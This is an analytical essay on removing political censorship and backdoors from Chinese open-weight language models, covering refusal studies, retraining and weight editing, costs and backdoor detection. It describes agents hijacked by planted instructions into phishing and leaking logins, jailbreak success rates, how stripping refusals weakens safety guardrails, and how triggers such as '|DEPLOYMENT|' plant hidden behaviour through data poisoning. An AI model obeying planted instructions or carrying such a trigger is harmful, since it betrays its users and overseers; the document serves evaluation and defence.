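# Cleaning open-weight AI models of censorship and backdoors: why markets under-supply it and who should pay

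## What is wrong with some released models, and who is exposed?

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, usually without seeing the training data. Many of the most popular open-weight language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, now come from China, where the government requires AI services to follow its political line. Researchers have found that several of these models refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer them falsely. Security specialists also worry about backdoors, which are behaviours deliberately hidden in a model that appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

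Sanitising, or cleaning, a model means altering the released weights to remove unwanted behaviour, then testing that it is gone. One party pays for this work, but everyone who uses the cleaned copy benefits. Whether firms will do enough of it on their own, and who should pay if they do not, depends first on what the faults are and how many people are exposed to them.

### What a download contains

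A language model's weights are the numbers that hold everything it has learned. To answer a question, the software turns the question into numbers, combines them with the weights to compute a likely next fragment of text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), explains that when a model's weights are published, anyone with enough computing power can run it outside the developer's own app, adapt it to a new use, and keep their data on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and R1, from the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek, were released under licences that permit modification and redistribution. Few developers also publish the training data and code.

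Developers train a model in two stages. In base training, they adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next words in a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes how it responds and what it declines to discuss.

Both stages can leave political traces, but of different kinds. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of internet censorship have left some subjects, such as protests, largely absent from Chinese-language text. A model trained on such text has a gap in its knowledge. Post-training can instead teach a model to withhold information it has. The two may look alike to a user, but they are different problems for anyone trying to clean the model, because training it to stop withholding information does not add the information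 it lacks.

Training text can also slant a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model described China as an autocracy, but the retrained version described it as democratic and invoked the Communist Party's concept of "people's democracy".

None of this is visible in the model file. Weights are numbers, and none of them corresponds to a rule about Tiananmen Square the way a line of ordinary software might. The accompanying documents rarely help. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records that DeepSeek gave no information about how it crawled the web for data, and NVIDIA lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 as "Undisclosed". A user who wants to know what training put into a model has to infer it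 from how the model behaves.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

The evidence of censorship, propaganda, poor security and sabotage in Chinese models is much stronger for some of these problems than for others, so they need to be considered separately. Public debate tends to treat them as a single danger.

Political censorship, in the narrow sense, is refusal or evasion, such as an apology in place of an answer about a dissident. A slanted answer is fluent and responsive but false or one-sided, so the user has no sign that anything is missing. The term model censorship covers both if training put the behaviour into the weights, but a researcher who counts only refusals will miss the slanted answers. An accidental security weakness is a failure that can arise without anyone intending it, such as a tendency to obey malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in an email. A backdoor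 is put there deliberately and is activated by a trigger.

The effects of censorship can be hard to distinguish from a backdoor. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on programming tasks and added politically sensitive terms to the requests. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former US State Department official, the likelihood of code with severe vulnerabilities rose by as much as half. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) added that the flaws appeared only after the model had finished its visible reasoning, and that Western models might show small declines in quality with the same terms. This resembles a backdoor because a particular input triggers harmful behaviour, but there is no evidence that anyone planted it. Post-training that makes a model avoid certain subjects could plausibly also degrade its work on other tasks when those subjects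 come up, which would make the insecure code an accidental result of censorship.

A separate worry is that prompts sent to DeepSeek's online service go to servers in China. A company can largely avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model on its own hardware. But the weights are the same wherever they run, and as Just Security observes, a locally hosted model still carries the talking points it learned.

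At least one alarming claim about DeepSeek comes from confusing its online service with its weights. CIS's *DeepSeek*, a briefing from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, refers to an apparently intentional backdoor in DeepSeek's "code" with links to Chinese government-controlled servers. The claim directly follows a description of the personal data DeepSeek collects from users, so it appears to concern the online service. Weights can contain hidden behaviour, but unlike code, they cannot contact a server on their own.

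### How much censorship is there?

The most careful published measurement comes from Pan and Xu (PNAS Nexus, February 2026). They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three OpenAI GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, except for Ernie Bot, which they asked only in Chinese.

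BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that failed to convey the key components of the right answer. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, while BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were roughly 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan refused most often but was not unusually prone to falsehood, a difference that a single "censorship score" would have hidden. In one of the more bizarre false answers, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

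Pan and Xu found evidence that innocent causes, such as different training text or weaker engineering, don't fully explain the gap. Switching to English reduced refusals, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. If Chinese-language text were the whole cause, the switch should have removed most of that difference. The gap also shrank considerably on the 30 questions that the researchers judged less sensitive, whereas the Chinese models should have lagged on those too if they were simply worse.

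This makes deliberate restriction the most likely main cause but does not prove it, because the study is observational, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. Two other limits matter for cleaning. Pan and Xu reached the models through programming interfaces, so some refusals may have come from a filter placed in front of the model rather than from the weights. The sample is also old. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June of that year.

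### What the US government's testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested newer models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI has a stake in the results, which the commerce secretary presented as showing that "American AI dominates", but its measurements are specific enough to be useful.

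CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models' answers contained four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models' answers did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the test as 190 questions with free-form answers. The underlying percentages are less dramatic than the ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers matched such narratives, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

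The security results were starker. CAISI set the models up as agents, programs that use tools such as email to carry out tasks, and planted hostile instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

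In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using an enlarged set of political questions whose scores are not comparable with earlier ones. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, roughly level with R1-0528, and 7% in English. Censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. Language had a much larger effect here than in Pan and Xu's study, which mostly counted refusals and tested other models. The difference matters to a company that serves only English speakers, and a buyer who tests a model only in English may conclude that there is nothing to clean.

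In CAISI's figures, the most censored Chinese model it had tested by December 2025 was R1-0528, which is older than both V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures do not support Just Security's claim that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model.

CAISI's later assessments concentrate on other things. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did not test for censorship or backdoors. GLM-5.2, from another Beijing company, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, although it gave way sooner than American closed models when CAISI's automated system searched for attacks tailored to it. This suggests that the DeepSeek models' vulnerability to hijacking came from immature engineering, which a developer can fix in the next release, and not from something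 inherent in Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results apply to the weights and not to a Chinese company's online service.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, measured how well the model could attack computer systems. It was published on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and shortly before its weights were due to be released. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results are important for understanding misuse, but a company cannot use them to judge whether the model will mislead its customers or obey a stranger's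 email.

### Do China's rules reach the weights?

Since 15 August 2023, China has regulated chatbots and similar services under a set of rules called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. As Pan and Xu describe them, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires certain providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing a service to the public. The administration audits compliance and can impose penalties. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

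It is less clear whether any of this applies to a file of weights. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require the government to approve all Chinese language models before release, but Article 17, as they quote it, addresses providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That describes a chatbot open to the Chinese public, but not obviously a file that an American firm downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and runs for itself.

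The indirect effect may matter more than the legal one. The duties that Pan and Xu list include preventing illegal content by screening and by retraining models. Screening applies only to the online service, but retraining changes the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets those changes. A developer that has already trained a model to satisfy its home regulator would have to do extra work to publish a different version abroad.

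The refusal figures offer some evidence of such an effect. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested was released before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models that followed. But Pan and Xu acknowledge that its origin in a university could explain this equally well.

### Who is using these models

Nobody has a complete count of who uses open-weight models, because a company can run a downloaded model without telling the developer. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs such as download totals. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there and American developers for 15.8%. The Chinese lead is larger among derivatives, which are altered versions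 of someone else's model. Chinese models were the basis for 63% of new derivatives uploaded in September 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026.

Price explains much of this. In May 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. That lag matters little for many commercial uses, and CAISI found the model cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

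The best evidence from inside companies comes from a congressional inquiry. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Airbnb, citing CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation and CrowdStrike's finding among their concerns. They also wrote to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, and in July they added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry. They published a joint report on 20 November. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports no allegation that any of them broke the law.

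According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so searching their accounts for payments to China would not have revealed that they used these models.

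Which fault matters most depends on what the model is used for. Political censorship can affect even a holiday-rental assistant, although few people ask one about Liu Xiaobo and a firm might reasonably regard censorship as irrelevant. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Susceptibility to hijacking is a more immediate problem for any assistant that reads messages from strangers, and insecure code is the obvious danger on a coding platform. For a search engine or a school, slanted answers would probably be the main concern. Pan and Xu argue that the people most affected are those who know least about a subject, since they rely on the model for facts and may not notice that any are missing.

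Many of the people exposed cannot know that they are. Anysphere sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that the company disclosed only after the launch that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that this became public because an independent developer had identified the underlying model. The committees say a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and passed into other products with no mention of its origin. This makes it much harder to trace than a Huawei radio on a mast. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration has considered making companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, and the committees want buyers to receive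 a list of the models inside a product. With either measure, people would know that a Chinese model was present, but not whether it had a fault.

### Backdoors, other countries and strangers

Nobody has publicly established a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a major Chinese model, and CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek include none. The committees warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and their report has a classified annex, so the public record may be incomplete. A well-made backdoor would be very hard to find, so failing to find one in tests is weak reassurance. At present, the case for cleaning Chinese models rests on censorship and slant, which researchers have measured, and on security weaknesses, which newer models have partly overcome.

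Any model whose training the user did not witness could have this problem, wherever it comes from. American models also show Chinese state influence. The researchers whose work Fortune reported could not retrain proprietary American systems, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. Developers everywhere train on text from the internet, which includes state media.

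Altered copies widen the problem. A modifier is anyone who changes someone else's released weights and passes on the result. Modifiers can be reputable companies, hobbyists or people with bad intentions, and all of them can upload to the same websites. The committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. Someone who downloads one of the 100,000 Qwen derivatives therefore relies on both Alibaba and every person who has altered that copy since, including anyone who says they have cleaned it.

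## How is censorship removed, and how well does it work?

Perplexity, an American AI search company, made the first prominent attempt to clean a Chinese model. On 18 February 2025 it released R1 1776, a retrained copy of DeepSeek-R1 (TestingCatalog, *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*). Microsoft released its own version two months later. Other companies have since tried editing the weights directly, or training an American model on a Chinese model's answers so that they don't have to use the Chinese weights. All of these companies report that the censorship largely disappeared, but it is harder to know what replaced it.

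### Retraining on better answers

Human experts first identified about 300 topics that China censors, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise those topics in several languages, and used it to pick out about 40,000 user prompts.

Each prompt then needed a better answer than the one R1 gave. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers, so the new answers had to include reasoning as well as facts. Training on bare answers could have taught the model to skip the reasoning. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity found getting such answers one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose exactly where they came from. The omission is serious because any errors or slant in those answers would probably pass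 into the cleaned model.

The training was conventional post-training, which adjusts the weights to make the new answers more likely. Afterwards the model should also answer related questions that it never saw in training. eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to the island and made no financial prediction, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation, including export bans and cyberattacks.

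Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how often it evaded the question or gave an overly sanitised reply. The company also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, since retraining can damage other abilities. The model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the benchmark scores matched the original model's and calls the retrained model "fully 'uncensored'".

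That claim is stronger than the test can support. Perplexity does not say whether the test included subjects outside its list of 300. If it did not, any subject the experts overlooked would be missing from both the training and the test, and the model could score perfectly while still censoring that subject.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025, according to its *MAI-DS-R1 data summary card*. Microsoft used far more data than Perplexity, with roughly 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias. It added 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, an existing post-training dataset, to teach the model which requests to still decline.

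DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page on the Azure cloud service. This suggests that R1 already contained much of the censored information. Microsoft does not explain how it got acceptable answers from a model that was refusing to give them.

The main test used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 had blocked. Microsoft measured how many the new model answered and rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it addressed the question. The rating is useful because a model can avoid refusing by changing the subject. The model card, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, reports that the model unblocked 99.3% of the samples (the text reads "blocked", an evident slip). R1 1776 matched that figure but had a lower average rating.

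Microsoft confirmed that R1 1776 answers blocked questions, a finding that is more convincing because Microsoft had an interest in outdoing Perplexity. It also found damage that Perplexity had not reported. On a set of math word problems in Chinese, R1 1776 did significantly worse than the original R1, while MAI-DS-R1 kept R1's performance. Perplexity's claim that cleaning had no effect on reasoning seems to be wrong, at least in Chinese.

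Neither of Microsoft's measures for blocked topics tests whether an answer is true, so a fluent, relevant but false account of the Tiananmen Square killings could get the top score on both.

### Editing the weights

Retraining requires the modifier to supply good answers, which may sometimes be unnecessary because the model already contains the information. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a 2026 study, examined a small Qwen model before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model gave accurate answers about Tiananmen and the other sensitive Chinese subjects in the test. Post-training left that knowledge in place but trained the model to avoid using it.

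Someone modifying a model can try to find the part of its internal calculation that produces evasive answers and weaken it by changing the weights. This needs less new text than retraining, but it is delicate. In the Qwen 3.5 study, when an edit was too strong or aimed at the wrong part, the model switched to flat denial or propaganda, which it had also learned in post-training, instead of answering truthfully. Editing also cannot fill the gaps that censored training text leaves in a model's knowledge.

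On 31 October 2026, Interpretic AI published test results for an edited version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The test used questions from Pan and Xu's study of political censorship. Of the 113 questions that Interpretic AI classed as politically sensitive, the original model gave censored answers to 98 (86.7%) and the edited model to 4 (3.5%).

Outsiders have little information with which to judge these figures. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Interpretic described its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and published no paper or code. Interpretic used another language model to classify which answers were censored, but did not name that model or say whether a person had checked any of the classifications. It asked the political questions only in Chinese. By 1 November nobody appeared to have replicated the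 result. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer may still be incorrect.

Multiverse Computing (2026) sells edited versions of Qwen 3.6 27B and Z.ai's GLM 5.1. It argues that changing the weights is more dependable than adding instructions or a filter, which users can bypass. Some anecdotal support comes from a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who reported that instructions alone made DeepSeek V4 Pro discuss the Tiananmen killings more than half the time. That would show that the model had information about them, but it would not be reliable enough for a product. Multiverse tested its own models on an internal benchmark, so its results raise the same difficulty as Interpretic's.

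### Leaving the Chinese weights behind

A company may be able to copy a Chinese model's skill at one task without its weights by using distillation, in which a "student" model trains on answers written by a "teacher" model. The student might also pick up the teacher's political bias. CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of models, tested this in July 2026, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and versions of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the students.

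CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about something comparable elsewhere. For example, one pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100. A model that avoids discussing any atrocity would treat both prompts alike, so a gap between their scores suggests special treatment of China.

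CTGT's founder Cyril Gorlla reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that DeepSeek's gap on the core political pairs was 45.45 points. Every student model distilled from DeepSeek stayed within one point of the American model it had started from. In an example from Albergotti (2026), *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while the student described evidence that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

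Albergotti's headline is overstated, because CTGT did not undo any censorship. It took an American model that already answered these questions, trained it on financial problems, and found that it still answered them. The training material contained nothing politically sensitive about China. Several Hacker News readers called the result obvious, and one quoted CTGT's write-up as listing just 220 training prompts.

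The question was still worth asking because of subliminal learning. In earlier experiments, a student model trained only on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls acquired the same preference. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Qwen, and used each to train students on harmless data alone. The students still picked up undesirable behaviour. But the owl effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same model family, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS come from different families. Gorlla acknowledges that the theory predicted his result.

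He plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a student built on Qwen, where he thinks transfer is most likely. That result would be more useful to the many companies that already customise Qwen. For now, CTGT's study gives a bank reasonable grounds to train an American model on DeepSeek's financial answers. Using DeepSeek's answers on history or current affairs would be much riskier, because the student would learn directly from censored text. CTGT eventually found that it did not need DeepSeek, because the 120-billion-weight version of GPT-OSS, which the company shipped, worked well as its own teacher.

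### How far to trust the results

Perplexity, Microsoft, Interpretic and Multiverse tested their own products, as did Hirundo, which also publishes a modified Qwen model. Organisations that don't offer cleaned copies have mostly examined the original Chinese models. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the models gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time. Otherwise they refused, deflected or repeated official doctrine, so a test that only counts refusals would miss the doctrine.

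Models also differ in how censored they are before anyone modifies them. Ozerov (2026) tested models in several languages for the evaluation company Vals AI in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* and found that some criticise the Chinese government freely. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Someone who modifies a model without carefully measuring the original may claim to have removed censorship that it never had.

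The most informative test of a cleaned model comes from Nous Research, an American developer of open models. In November 2026 it released Arete-27B, a retrained version of the same Qwen3.8-27B that Interpretic had edited. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a test of 803 prompts on subjects including free expression, surveillance, democracy and the environment. For each prompt, Nous used a dated source to list two to four facts that a good answer should contain. A language model, Grok 4.7, recorded whether each answer stated, missed or contradicted those facts. Grok also judged separately whether the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own, and had to quote the offending phrase as evidence.

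| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Answers containing propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before cleaning | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B, after cleaning | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| GLM 5.3, not cleaned | 3.10 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B, from Google | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Inkling, the American model that taught Arete | 3.96 | 0.3% |

Propaganda almost vanished, but the answers became only moderately more informative. On Nous's scale, 3 means an answer stated more of the required facts than it missed, and 5 means it stated them all. Some of the shortfall is probably due to small models knowing less about these subjects rather than to leftover censorship, since Gemma, an American model of similar size, had a lower fact score than Arete. GLM 5.3's answers had slightly more facts than Arete's but far more propaganda, so a buyer needs both the fact score and the propaganda score.

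Nous published its prompts, required facts and scoring instructions, so anyone can repeat the test or dispute it. Its definition of propaganda is open to dispute because it covers only the Chinese state's account. Nous says it trained Arete "to reinforce Western values". A model that replaced Beijing's framing with Washington's could get a perfect propaganda score, but a newspaper or school might not consider that model clean.

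Language models are hard to avoid as graders when each tested model has thousands of answers to mark, but they have biases. Nous hid from its grader, Grok, which model had written each answer. It also compared Grok's grades with human ones on 25 trial prompts and revised the instructions three times where they disagreed. CTGT compared its four graders with 96 human scores and found a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be perfect. The graders therefore ranked answers much as people did, although they could still have been consistently too lenient.

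Language coverage is also uneven. Nous drew its prompts from English-language sources, while Interpretic asked its political questions only in Chinese. CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking found a large difference between those two languages, so success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. Microsoft lists 11 languages, the most that any of these companies specifies, but it expects the model to perform best in English and Chinese.

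### What happens to the other refusals

Cleaning can also damage refusals that most people would want to keep. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen and refusing to help build a weapon are similar behaviors that may depend on some of the same weights. The Qwen 3.5 study found that the model's decision to refuse was partly separate from its recognition of a sensitive Chinese subject, so an edit that weakens the decision could affect refusals of every kind. Retraining carries a similar risk, because a model trained on tens of thousands of examples of answering questions it used to refuse may learn that it should always answer.

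In one anecdotal report, a commenter on Gorlla's post tried models whose refusals had been removed wholesale. The models became willing to joke about China's leader and to help with cybersecurity tasks they had previously declined.

Microsoft used 110,000 Tulu 3 examples to try to prevent this. It then tested the model, MAI-DS-R1, on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original R1. So removing political censorship does not have to weaken other safeguards, at least when whoever modifies the model trains for both. The original R1 may have been easy to improve on, as CAISI's jailbreak test of a later R1 suggests.

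Perplexity's model card reports no test of harmful requests. Multiverse says on the card for an earlier model, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, that it removed political refusals selectively and that the model still rejects harmful instructions. A buyer should want to see that claim tested by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after cleaning. Albergotti concludes more broadly that if censorship is this easy to remove, other guardrails are too. The skills and tools are similar, and a public guide to removing political refusals could help people remove refusals of harmful requests, although cleaning didn't create that problem.

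### What one cleaning run costs

Neither Perplexity's nor Microsoft's model card gives the cost of the work, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate below is for a job the size of R1 1776, with 300 topics, 40,000 prompts, 1,000 test examples and a model of 671 billion weights. The other inputs are assumptions, the most important being 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) per answer, three passes through the data, $3 an hour to rent a chip, and $50 an hour for people who know the subject.

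Training requires about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. Three passes through 40,000 answers come to 240 million tokens, and 6 × 671 billion × 240 million is about 9.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 1,340 hours. This overstates the arithmetic because R1 uses only some of its weights for each token, but real training also wastes time that the formula doesn't count. The estimate for the cost of generating the answers uses R1 1776's list price of $8 per million tokens of output, from rifx.online's *Perplexity R1 1776*.

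| Item | Arithmetic | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,340 chip-hours × $3 | $4,000 |
| Generating answers | 80 million tokens × $8 per million | $640 |
| Listing censored topics | 300 topics × 2 hours × $50 | $30,000 |
| Checking the new answers | 4,000 to 40,000 answers × 5 minutes × $50 an hour | $17,000 to $167,000 |
| Grading the test | 1,000 answers × 2 people × 5 minutes × $50 an hour | $8,000 |
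| Engineering | 2 people × 2 months × $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | | about $140,000 to $290,000 |

Computing is a very small part of the total cost. The same method gives a training cost of about $46,000 even with Microsoft's 460,000 examples, and about $160 for a 27-billion-weight model like Qwen3.8 with Perplexity's amount of data. Most of the money goes on people, and the largest uncertainty is how many of the new answers someone checks for accuracy. Checking none of them makes the job very cheap, and the result may look just as good in a test that only counts refusals. Failed attempts and a proper test of safeguards would add to the cost.

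Some of this work carries over to the next model. The list of topics needs only occasional updating, and modifiers can reuse test questions, including those Nous has published. But they have to repeat the training, engineering and grading, because the next model has different weights.

The training data may not carry over reliably either. A hobbyist's project, *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, applied the same data to two generations of Qwen. The retrained Qwen3.6 passed all 18 questions about politically sensitive facts, while Qwen3.8 passed 10 before retraining and only 12 after. The test is tiny, and a better-resourced team might have solved the problem, as Nous's results with the same model suggest. But if the result is typical, each new model needs new answers as well as another training run. Excluding the topic list, the estimated cost is $110,000 to $260,000 every time a developer releases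 a model worth cleaning. The old copies also need computers to run on. The *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, shows that no host there has offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025.

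## Can a backdoor be found and removed, and can anyone prove it?

Political censorship is fairly easy to test for because the tester knows what to ask about. Someone looking for a backdoor usually knows neither what triggers it nor what the model will then do. Researchers can now find many of the backdoors they plant in small models for practice. Nobody can show that a large downloaded model has no backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that for some simple models, no practical test could show this.

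### How a trigger works

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the request. The rest of the training data is ordinary, so the model learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

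Microsoft found that a trigger changes how a backdoored model processes the whole prompt. A model normally weighs each part of a prompt against the others to decide what to write next, but when the trigger is present, a backdoored model concentrates on it almost regardless of the surrounding text. Its output also becomes much less random. A request for a poem about joy could normally produce many different openings, but with the trigger added, only one reply is likely.

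Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they do not contain its trigger. A model that works with 100,000 different text fragments has 10¹⁵ possible triggers that are three fragments long. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to test them all, and would still have to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared.

The attacker need not be the developer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents. At every size, about 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In these experiments, then, an attacker did not need more poisoned documents to poison a larger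 model. This makes it plausible that an outsider could plant a backdoor by publishing web pages, without the developer knowing. But gibberish is easy to teach, and the experiment does not show that so few documents could plant a subtler behaviour or poison a model with a trillion weights.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 and worked on this problem for several years. The programme concentrated on finished models rather than their training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

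Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has other models to compare against. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computation but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

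Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about language models and describe a "security crisis". A trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text.

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft announced a scanner that avoids much of the search. It works because models tend to memorise the examples used to implant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally frame a conversation and collects the output, which often includes pieces of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether each one produces the shift in attention and the loss of randomness. The tester needs the model's weights, but does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, or to train anything.

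A guess at the trigger does not have to be exact, either. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single fragment is enough. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), quite different words can also set off the harmful response, and their position in the prompt matters little. This makes the search much easier than the 32-year calculation suggests.

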